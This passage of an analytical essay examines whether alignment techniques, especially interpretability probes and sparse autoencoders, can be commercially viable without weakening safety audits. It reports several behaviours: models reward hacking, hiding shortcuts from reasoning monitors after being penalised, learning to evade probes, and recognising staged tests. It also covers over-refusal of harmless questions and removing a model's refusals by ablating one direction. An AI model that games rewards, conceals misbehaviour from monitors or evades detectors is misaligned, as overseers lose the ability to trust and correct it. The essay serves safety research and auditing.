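*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* has a model generate many candidate plans, combine the best and refine them, which makes it much better at planning. Nothing in Rosenblatt's summary suggests the plans are safer, and a model with a harmful goal would benefit just as much. *Critique Fine-Tuning* improves a model's mathematics by training it to criticise wrong solutions instead of copying right ones. *Step-KTO*, a form of process supervision, also improves mathematics by marking each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Checking a model's reasoning could help people supervise it, but the reported gain is in correct answers.

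*RAG-Reward* is a better example. It rewards a model for answering accurately from documents it has looked up, which reduces invented facts. Invented facts do real harm, and customers already pay to avoid them.

*Aligner* comes closest to what AE Studio needs. A small second model corrects the main model's answers and makes them more helpful, honest and harmless. But the second model has to run on every answer, so a developer pays for the improvement each time.

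Two more examples are evidence of a trade-off. In one study, averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF kept most of the alignment with minimal loss of ability, so the tax was small but still positive. In another, RLHF with several goals produced a range of models that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour differently. These models are "Pareto-optimal", meaning none can improve on one goal without losing on another, although Rosenblatt describes the result as avoiding sacrifices.

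Rosenblatt claims only that the examples undermine the assumption that safety is always a drain, not that every alignment technique has a negative tax. The examples do undermine that assumption, but they give much less support to the stronger hope that developers who chase performance will adopt whatever reduces the worst dangers. Only *Aligner* and the study with several goals list harmlessness among the results.

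### Safetywashing

Many safety benchmarks can't show whether a technique has reduced a danger or only improved quality. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical.

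TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81% with capability. ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, had a correlation of 82%, about the same as that between SAT and ACT mathematics scores. About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

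Measures of social bias, however, had little correlation with capability. A year before the GPT-4o update, resistance to flattery had a correlation of −67% with capability, so the more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

A high correlation can be good, because if more capable models really are more truthful, competition is already making models more truthful, which is what AE Studio wants. But safety researchers add little by working on problems that developers would solve anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommends that they work on problems that persist as models get larger. A search for profitable techniques may instead lead them to problems that developers are already solving.

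Later work suggests that the correlation between safety and capability scores can depend on how safety is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a general knowledge test when recognising safe and unsafe records counted equally, but 0.16 when only safe records counted. Under R-Judge's official scoring, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

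Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks. The correlation was −0.64 among the first seven models they tested, but 0.02 among 18 models. A handful of models and a single score are not enough to show that safety and capability rise together, or that improving one must reduce the other.

### What customers notice

Under market selection, developers may keep only some parts of a safety technique. The survival condition therefore applies to each part they can remove, as well as to the whole technique.

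Suppose RLHF costs a developer $20 million and brings in $100 million. Those figures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which costs $2 million, loses $5 million in sales to people whose harmless requests are blocked, and gains $3 million in sales to companies that don't want an embarrassing chatbot. RLHF as a whole makes $80 million, but the developer would make $4 million more by dropping the refusals. It will drop them and keep the rest unless it expects to pay at least that much in penalties or cares about something besides money.

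Refusals seem fairly easy to remove. For comparison, Yoon and colleagues used models from which someone had removed a single direction in the internal workings, which disables refusals and leaves most abilities intact. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that such results hold for particular models and don't show that all of a model's safety is a detachable filter.

Leading developers have kept refusals, and some refusals are good for business. A shop doesn't want its chatbot to insult people, and contractors rated InstructGPT's answers as more suitable for a customer assistant than GPT-3's. But refusing to help a stranger make a weapon mainly protects people who aren't customers. Training models to refuse such requests depends much more on penalties, reputation and the developer's own values.

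Commercial pressure can also weaken refusals without removing them. Sun and colleagues' first version of the 7-billion-parameter model refused 48% of the harmless questions that looked dangerous. Extra training on harmless questions cut this to 22%, but the share of harmful requests that got past the model's defences rose from about 1% to 4%. Customers would notice the drop in refusals immediately, but very few would ever notice that more harmful requests were getting through.

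## Interpretability as a commercial product

RLHF improved the product so quickly that nobody had to look for buyers, whereas interpretability began as research with no customers. Anthropic invested in interpretability from the start, and Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had brought no commercial return in its first four years. He said the value was "just starting to be a little bit in the distance", according to a transcript in The Singju Post.

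### The commercial argument

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) argues mainly from safety: developers can't see how a model reaches its answers, so they can't rule out that it will deceive people. The essay also suggests that interpretability could make money, because developers lose sales when nobody understands their models. Businesses avoid AI where a few mistakes would be very harmful, since nobody can say how bad the mistakes might get. Mortgage lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody understands. Models trained on DNA and proteins have found patterns that biologists would like to learn from but can't interpret.

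Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. This applies AE Studio's plan to one technique. Amodei also wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models, but thought it too early to mandate the tests because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

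Goodfire, a start-up founded in June 2024, is the best-known attempt to sell interpretability. In late 2023, its chief executive, Eric Ho, had argued that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits, and that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would end up well placed to work on long-term ones. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, describes this argument as part of how Goodfire began. His reasoning is similar to Elicit's argument about alignment windfalls.

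### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model represents text at each layer as lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability tools mostly work by reading or changing these activations.

A probe reads them for one property. Suppose a developer wants to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. It collects examples of honest and dishonest work and records the activations for each. With lists of only two numbers, the honest examples might average (1, 4) and the dishonest ones (3, 5). Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction (2, 1). To score a new piece of work at (3, 4), the probe multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

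$$2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$$

The honest average is 6 and the dishonest average is 11, so a score of 10 is suspicious. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes finding a signal for cheating by subtracting one such average from the other, using simple made-up code examples.

A probe is only useful to someone who already knows what to look for and has examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are meant for the opposite situation. Because concepts share space inside a model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Its training minimises

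$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt version, and no entry in *f* can be negative. The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding. The second, weighted by *λ*, penalises large entries and so pushes most of them to zero. The few entries that stay above zero for a given text, which researchers call features, often match something a person can name. Another AI model usually writes the names, based on the texts that activate each feature.

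Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would make these a small part of the total. Mapping a large model is expensive. To begin studying Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire had to record the activations of a single layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens a second, the recording alone would take almost a year.

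Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. Anthropic once strengthened a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is easier to sell when combined with detection. Goodfire offered a way to detect attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and strengthen the model's refusal feature only when one occurs.

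### Fixing errors

Nearly every customer would pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its 2026 funding announcement, reports as its main result of this kind that the company halved a language model's hallucinations, or invented facts. *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two of the founders, explains that Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations, then used it to steer the model and as a reward in further training. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the result to a single recent project. Goodfire presented the result as a demonstration and did not name a customer who had paid for it.

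Halving hallucinations is valuable, but RLHF roughly halved them for InstructGPT on some tasks without anyone examining the model's internals. Models may since have stopped making the easy mistakes, which would make a further halving more impressive. A fair test would compare two teams with the same budget and the same model, only one of which could use the probe.

Interpretability may be more distinctive when a developer knows what is wrong with a model but not why. Goodfire used the open models and training data of Ai2, a research institute, to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples. It then tested targeted fixes that preserved the broader improvements from training. A developer would otherwise have to guess which data was responsible and retrain to find out. But most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so they would have to show it to an outside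 company or build the tool themselves.

### Monitoring models in use

The clearest sale to an ordinary business is to Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, which uses a Goodfire detector to mark personal data in a text, token by token, before the text goes to an outside provider. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed Goodfire staff, reports that the detector had to work in English and Japanese, and that Goodfire trained it on invented examples because it couldn't use real customers' data.

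The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads everything and judges it. A probe is faster and cheaper because it reuses numbers that the first model has already calculated. It is also cheaper than a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire's staff acknowledged that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on the raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. For this kind of work, a customer may need only a probe, the simplest interpretability tool.

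Monitoring AI agents could become a much larger market. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Its probes caught some cases that a second model missed when reading the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire calls using a second model as judge slow and "prohibitively expensive". It has an interest in saying so, but the cost of monitoring is a real problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Probes would save a lot of computing if they could do even half of that work.

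### Cheaper misuse filters

The best evidence that interpretability can lower an alignment tax comes from Anthropic's filters against misuse. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check conversations for jailbreaks. These checks added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

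*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested probes for the same job. In its example, the main model has 46 layers, each with 4,096 numbers. A probe that reads all of them does one multiplication and one addition per number, for each token:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations}$$

A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe. Yet when the probes and the specially trained language models were both set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, they were about equally good at stopping requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

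That comparison used a fixed set of jailbreaks. Real attackers adjust their prompts when one fails, and might find one the probe misses. Anthropic's full system therefore combines probes with separate classifiers and runs the more computationally demanding check only on suspicious conversations. The system uses about one fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that checks every conversation in full.

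For a developer that spends $100 million a year on running its models, an overhead of 23.7% costs $23.7 million. A fortyfold reduction would cut that to about $600,000. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured its saving against a newer classifier than the one from 2025. The filter still has a positive alignment tax, because customers gain almost nothing when it stops a stranger from getting help with a weapon. But under the survival condition, an expected penalty of $600,000 is now enough to keep the filter running, and even modest concern for the company's reputation might be enough.

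None of this produced revenue for an interpretability company. Anthropic has its own researchers and full access to its models, so it could build the probes itself.

### Explanations for regulated industries

Lenders who are legally required to explain their decisions, as in Amodei's mortgage example, can use a simpler model instead of buying interpretability, so the requirement does not guarantee a market for it. A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments needs no separate explanation. Free software such as InterpretML already helps companies build models of this kind and examine more complicated ones. A lender would pay for a large neural network plus an explanation only if the combination predicted defaults much better than the scorecard.

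The explanation also has to be true. A feature that another AI has labelled "unstable income" may respond to something else, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, and a lender that relied on the label could break the law while believing it had complied. Contrary Research lists mislabelled features as one of Goodfire's main risks. Researchers also disagree about how well anyone understands large models. In October 2026 a Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, argued that neural networks may be much easier to understand than experts had thought. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If Hilton is even roughly right, researchers are far from being able to explain a single lending decision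 completely.

Goodfire's announcements name no bank or insurer among its partners. Contrary Research expected the market for "explainable AI" to grow from about $10 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2030, but that category includes far more than looking inside neural networks. This demand also depends on regulation, as some of 3M's savings did, so some of the revenue would disappear if lawmakers dropped the requirement to explain decisions.

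### Scientific discovery

Some AI models can predict things about cells or materials that scientists can't, and interpretability might reveal what the models have learned. Goodfire's best-known result came from a model built by Prima Mente, a healthcare AI start-up and one of its first customers. The model reads epigenetic data, meaning chemical marks and other features that affect how cells use DNA. Goodfire says the two companies studied the model's inner workings and identified a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, that could help detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

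An earlier project with the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, examined a DNA model called Evo 2. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one of its layers and found features for known biological structures, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells use to build proteins and the parts they cut out. The model had learned these boundaries without labels. Finding known structures is mainly a check that the method works, but Arc's co-founder, Patrick Hsu, said in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that the tools had also extracted new biological concepts.

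A cheaper method is least likely to be good enough in science. A sparse autoencoder might find a biomarker that nobody has thought of, which a probe can't look for. Researchers could search the original data with ordinary statistics, but the model may already have learned a pattern from among far more possibilities than they could test one by one.

It is less clear how much this is worth to Goodfire. A biomarker needs years of clinical testing before anyone can sell a diagnostic test based on it, and many fail. Once a laboratory knows what to measure, it may also no longer need the tool that found the biomarker. Goodfire could earn a large fee or a share of later profits from a few such discoveries, but this income would be more like the uneven returns of drug development than steady subscription revenue.

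Some partnerships are not simple sales. When Goodfire announced a genomic medicine collaboration with Mayo Clinic, it disclosed that the clinic has a financial interest in the technology. The announcement describes what the partners hope to find and mentions no payment.

### Investment and revenue

Investors have been enthusiastic about Goodfire, which raised $7 million in August 2024 and $50 million in April 2025, when it was valued at $200 million. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. OpenAI later considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

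These figures show what investors expect Goodfire to be worth. Goodfire's funding announcements don't include revenue, which would show that customers pay for its tools, or renewals, which would show that customers found the tools worth paying for again.

Under an early price list in 2025, Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for its Ember platform on the larger of two models and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the full allowance all year would process about 26 billion tokens and pay roughly $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed 200 such customers to earn $10 million a year. It could have negotiated higher limits or separate research contracts, and its $200 million valuation was not based on sales at its public prices.

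Contrary Research reported that the number of tokens Ember processed was almost tripling each month. It described the users as hundreds of researchers, some of whom came through hackathons, so revenue may not have grown much. By early 2026 Goodfire was instead looking for "a few select design partners", organisations that would work closely with its staff. Such partnerships can bring in larger fees, but they grow more slowly than software that customers use by themselves.

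At least one investor was interested in more than profit. Anthropic joined the 2025 round, its first direct investment in another company, and Amodei explained the decision by calling interpretability a foundation for the responsible development of powerful AI. An investor with that motive may accept a lower return, which helps the research survive but makes the valuation weaker evidence of demand.

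OpenAI's interest is better evidence, because a security breach had forced the company to halt training and shown it the harm that can come from not understanding its models. Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer of 2026, as OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In November, Goodfire became one of four outside groups assessing OpenAI's models from within the company, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains.

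The companies with the most to gain from interpretability are also the most able to do without buying it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have their own teams, and groups such as EleutherAI publish free tools. If the useful methods turn out to be simple ones like probes, interpretability could save developers a great deal of money while the companies that sell it earn very little. That would be enough for AE Studio's plan, which only requires that developers profit, but it would give private investors little reason to fund the next stage of research.

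### The price of readable models

Another approach is to build models that are easier to understand from the start. In November 2025 OpenAI published research on small language models trained with most of the connections between neurons forced to zero. This let researchers trace how the models carried out simple tasks. But OpenAI estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Matching a model that cost $10 million to train would therefore cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. No developer could afford that in a competitive market, and OpenAI treated the models as a way to study neural networks, not as a product.

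Guide Labs, a start-up, has tried a version that gives up much less performance. Its Steerling-8B model, released in February 2026, passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, so a user can see which concepts contributed to an answer. The company said the model was about 90% as capable as comparable models. A bank that needs explanations might accept the difference, but most API customers probably wouldn't if Leike was right about how sensitive they are to any loss of performance.

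Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they leave the original model unchanged, but they have disappointed some of their strongest supporters. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and it made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda, Smith and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by December the team had given up its wider goal of fully reverse-engineering models in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures whether its methods help to solve them.

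Google DeepMind's team was looking for usefulness to safety, not revenue, and came to prefer simple tools much as Goodfire did with Rakuten. Commercial pressure alone is therefore less likely to explain the popularity of probes.

### A partial offset so far

The record of interpretability is closest to the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. Anthropic wanted a safeguard, found the first one expensive, and invented another that costs much less but still doesn't pay for itself. The company's own policy prompted this innovation, rather than the law Porter would have expected, but the result resembles most of the environmental evidence, in which innovation repays part of the cost.

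The strong version of the claim would require interpretability to earn more than it costs. Rakuten's detector may do so for Rakuten, and a successful Alzheimer's test would earn many times its cost. But one detector in use and one promising discovery do not show that the field as a whole is profitable, particularly when the companies chose which projects to announce. INFORM's list of waste-reduction projects at chemical plants had the same weakness. Google DeepMind's report of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders is valuable partly because so few teams publish such results.

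Investors have paid for a search for profitable uses of interpretability, the kind of search Porter thought would require a rule. Goodfire alone has raised more than $200 million for it. But investors, unlike a regulated firm, can stop whenever another investment looks better.

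## Whether interpretability that sells still serves safety

A company that buys a hallucination detector wants its users to run into fewer errors. A safety auditor wants to know whether a model has a dangerous fault that nobody has noticed. Both might use the same kind of probe, but the company can check the results by looking up a few of the model's claims, while the auditor often has nothing to check them against.

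### What a customer wants and what an auditor needs

An imperfect probe can be good enough for a common fault but not for a rare one. Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a month and a tenth of them contain an invented fact. If a probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, about 91% of its alarms will be correct. If an equally accurate probe looks for sabotage, and sabotage happens in one conversation in a million, it will catch 9 of the 10 cases but also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11,000 will be correct.

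The sabotage probe will probably be less accurate as well. A developer can collect thousands of invented facts by checking a model's answers against the web, but nobody has a comparable collection of real sabotage. Researchers have to stage the examples, and a model may recognise them as tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that he doesn't trust any existing lie detectors, and that developers' use of interpretability in safety reports is still experimental.

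Debugging serves both groups. Goodfire argues that with good interpretability tools, OpenAI might have traced its testers' vague unease about the flattering GPT-4o to specific changes in behaviour, and to their causes, before the release. OpenAI would then not have had to withdraw it, and a safety team could use the same tools to investigate suspicions of something worse. Misuse filters also serve both groups, and Nanda considers them the only important use of model internals that anyone has clearly demonstrated.

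In all these cases the developer only reads the model's internals, without changing the model. A customer can run a probe on every conversation, and the probe stays just as useful to an auditor. It can become less useful when a developer uses it to train the model.

### How flagged errors can fall faster than real ones

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model generates. Checking facts with a web search is slow and expensive, while a probe scores an answer almost immediately. This makes it tempting to reward the model for answers the probe classifies as true.

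Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question and can respond in three ways. Its reward is a usefulness score minus the probe's estimate of how likely the response is to contain a falsehood. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Response | Usefulness | Probe's estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an answer, in hesitant wording | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Invents an answer, in confident wording | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
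| Admits that it doesn't know | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Training makes the response with the highest reward more common, so this model will learn to invent answers confidently. If a better probe gave the confidently invented answer 0.7, that answer's reward would drop to 0.1 and the model would learn to admit ignorance.

Over many questions, a model will probably correct some of its errors and replace others with errors that the probe misses. Suppose it makes 1,000 errors before training, and the probe flags 800 of them. After training, 300 of the 800 have become correct answers, 400 have become errors that the probe misses, and 100 are unchanged.

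| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the probe flags | 800 | 100 |
| Errors the probe misses | 200 | 600 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 700 |

Flagged errors have fallen by 87.5% and real errors by 30%. The customer still has a better product, but the auditor's probe now catches only one error in seven, down from four in five.

Customers' complaints will eventually expose the gap if the errors are invented facts, but not if they are hidden faults that have done no harm yet.

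Sometimes the signal improves but the result doesn't. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, researchers had a robot's control model propose several sets of actions, then used features from a sparse autoencoder to choose among them. The chosen actions scored much higher on those features than randomly chosen ones, but the robot was no more successful at its tasks. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it.

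### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants to use interpretability in training anyway, and thinks it can do so safely. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes ordinary training as guesswork in which developers train a model, test it, change the data and try again. "Intentional design" would instead show developers what a model is about to learn from each example and let them choose which parts to keep.

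McGrath's illustration is a set of mathematics solutions written in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculates how strongly the text bears on each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *f<sub>i</sub>(t)* is how active feature *i* is at token *t*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's direction. The gradient *g<sub>t</sub>* describes how changing the activations at token *t* would affect the model's training score. Features with large values show what the model is likely to learn, which here includes pirate speech and a habit of starting sentences with "So".

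Subtracting the pirate directions from each update fails because the data still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath's principle is to avoid working against the training process and to use algorithms that change what the model learns without rewarding workarounds. Eventually, another AI with a written set of principles might decide what the model should learn from every example. So far, Goodfire can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

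If this worked, it would help with a serious safety problem. Models learn unintended lessons from their data, and developers currently have to guess what they are.

### The hallucination experiment

The programme's first published test is the hallucination project that Goodfire advertised to investors. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. One probe picks out the factual claims in the model's answer, and a second estimates which are false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and those grades provide the reward.

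Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled the examples used to train the probes. Using Gemini to provide the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model can't improve its score by changing its own activations. They also kept the probes simple to leave fewer loopholes, and made the reward depend on whether the response is clear and on topic. A model could still reduce its errors by making fewer claims, but this one made 63.6 checkable claims per answer before training and 63.4 after.

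The full system had 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer errors on its own. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and fixing the flagged errors themselves accounted for 13. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model had 31% fewer hallucinations. A customer could therefore get more than half of the improvement without training the model against any probe.

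The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. That is useful in a chat application, but an auditor could not rely on a detector that misses 44% of false claims, particularly if it missed the most important ones.

The reward probes also seem to have survived the training. In a check on a single training run, they worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. The monitoring probes still worked too, but that is weaker evidence, since the training never rewarded the model for evading them. The evidence is also limited because Gemini both labelled the probes' training examples and judged the final results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes may have learned to accept it as well, and the evaluation would not reveal the problem. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary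 of the work, reasonably calls the survival of the probes "only a first data point".

### The case against training on interpretability

The standard objection to using interpretability in training predates Goodfire. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz later called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve everything else for detecting misbehavior.

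A frozen copy answers part of this objection, because it stops the model from hiding a thought by representing it differently. But Byrnes points out that a model may stumble on a way to deceive people that doesn't set off the alarm. The reward will then make that behaviour more common, even though nothing in the training pushed the model to find it. The confident inventions in the earlier example would spread this way even with a frozen copy.

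Critics who replied to Nanda also argued that training against a model's activations would leave auditors with nothing else to inspect. If a developer trains a model's output to look good, an auditor can still read its written reasoning, and if the developer trains the reasoning too, the auditor can still examine the activations. But if the developer also trains against the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the model may only have learned to hide it.

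They also distrusted developers' incentives, because they thought developers adopt a useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it does harm. A probe that seemed to eliminate reward hacking would be very attractive, and a developer might well use it in training without keeping a separate detector to confirm that the reward hacking had stopped.

### The case for it

Nanda's defence begins with the fact that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Developers routinely train on a model's output, even though this can teach the model to look good rather than be good. Nanda wants researchers to run experiments on whether training on internals is worse before anyone rules the method out.

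Training on internals could also, in principle, favour a model that behaves well because it has good aims over one that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched. If the two models produce the same outputs in every test, a reward based on output treats them alike.

Training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward, so even an imperfect detector can work if it is harder to fool than the good behaviour is to learn. Hallucination is a favourable case because admitting ignorance is easy. Cheating on a coding task that the model can't solve honestly is a much harder case. Other experiments with probes fit this pattern. Models have often learned to behave honestly when they had an honest route to a high reward and the penalty for setting off the probe was strong, and they have learned to evade the probe when they had no such route.

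Nanda also doubts that training against one probe would ruin every interpretability tool. A more complex detector may still work after a simple one fails, and a developer may be able to train a new probe on the finished model. Nanda worries more about developers who repeatedly retrain the probe during training, since this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

Nanda makes a good case for research, but the critics' point about incentives matters more for a commercial strategy. A developer can sell the improvement it gets from using a detector in training, while leaving the detector out gives it nothing to sell. Nanda thinks leading developers are unlikely to adopt these methods soon because their training systems are hard to change, but one critic estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days.

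### Evidence from written reasoning

Evidence already exists about the effects of training a model against another kind of monitor, one that searches its written reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

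Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes another figure from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a 26% increase in features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating. If cheating itself rose by the same amount, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the model's references to cheating would have reported a large improvement.

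This was a small run, separate from any model Google released. But in a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Google cites the result to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Probes may hold up better than written reasoning. A model can leave an incriminating sentence out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut, but it may need the internal representation of cheating in order to cheat. An auditor can also train a second probe on another layer, while a second reader of the reasoning can't recover what the model left out. Still, the Google penalty was an accident, and a developer that intends to keep a detector out of training may accidentally train against it too.

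### Faster capabilities and slower sharing

Interpretability could also speed up the development of more capable AI. McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn much more from the same data and computing power, and a reward that takes little compute and measures qualities that are hard to check would be useful for much besides honesty. McGrath answers that Goodfire wants to learn from specialised scientific models rather than build a general superintelligence, and that it also wants alignment methods to keep up with other companies because they are racing ahead.

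That answer covers Goodfire's own plans, but other companies can use its published methods for any purpose. So far the effect on capabilities looks small. Prasad and colleagues' model scored about the same as the original on standard tests, which is reassuring but makes the method harder to sell as a way to make models smarter.

Protecting auditing may require different limits than avoiding speeding up AI. Nanda guesses that using a model's internals to teach it tidier coding habits would do little damage to deception detectors, while using them to train against reward hacking might do more, because cheating and deception are closely related. But a safety team would want to train against reward hacking, whereas teaching tidier coding habits is closer to pure capability research.

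Companies that sell interpretability may also keep their best methods secret. Nanda doubts that a leading developer would pay much more for a technique than it would cost to rediscover, and puts the limit at about $25 million. A seller therefore has a reason to reveal as little as possible before the sale. Goodfire has still published its hallucination method in detail, along with the graded answers, and expects to release much more. Some of that research might not exist without investors' money. But Goodfire will find it harder to stay open if the training method becomes its main product.

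Some secrecy helps auditing, because once a detector's details are public, any developer can train against it, deliberately or by accident. Auditors could publish how a detector works in general and how well it performs, while keeping the particular probe and its test examples private. Secrecy is more harmful when a developer hides which detectors it has already used in training, because an auditor then can't tell whether a clean result means anything.

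### What would keep the safety use intact

Commercial use does little harm to auditing as long as developers use their probes only to monitor and debug. If they also train with them, an auditor needs detectors that were not used in training. McGrath suggests using cheap tools in training and slower, more thorough ones for a final test. This keeps costs down, since training uses a tool constantly and the final test happens once. But the two sets of tools must fail in different ways. McGrath acknowledges that many interpretability methods share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and says that all such solutions need extensive testing before being used on a leading model.

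Developers also need to measure real errors without using the detector, such as by having people check facts. Otherwise they can't distinguish the 30% improvement in the earlier example from the 87.5% one.

Even a detector that never supplies a reward can wear out. Suppose a developer's model is deceptive and a held-out detector has an 80% chance of catching it. The developer changes the training and tries again, up to ten times, without ever fixing the deception. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one version passes is

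$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

The developer would then release that version with a clean result. To prevent this, auditors would have to count the failed attempts, and developers would have to find the cause of a failure before testing again. Assessors who work inside a company can check this more easily than outsiders who see only the finished model.

All of this costs money and earns the developer very little. In the survival condition, a held-out detector has a small *b*, and the more accurate it is, the more the developer could gain by using it in training instead. Without an outside requirement or a strong commitment of its own, a developer under commercial pressure is likely to use up its best detectors first by training with them.

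## Safety features removed because they cost performance

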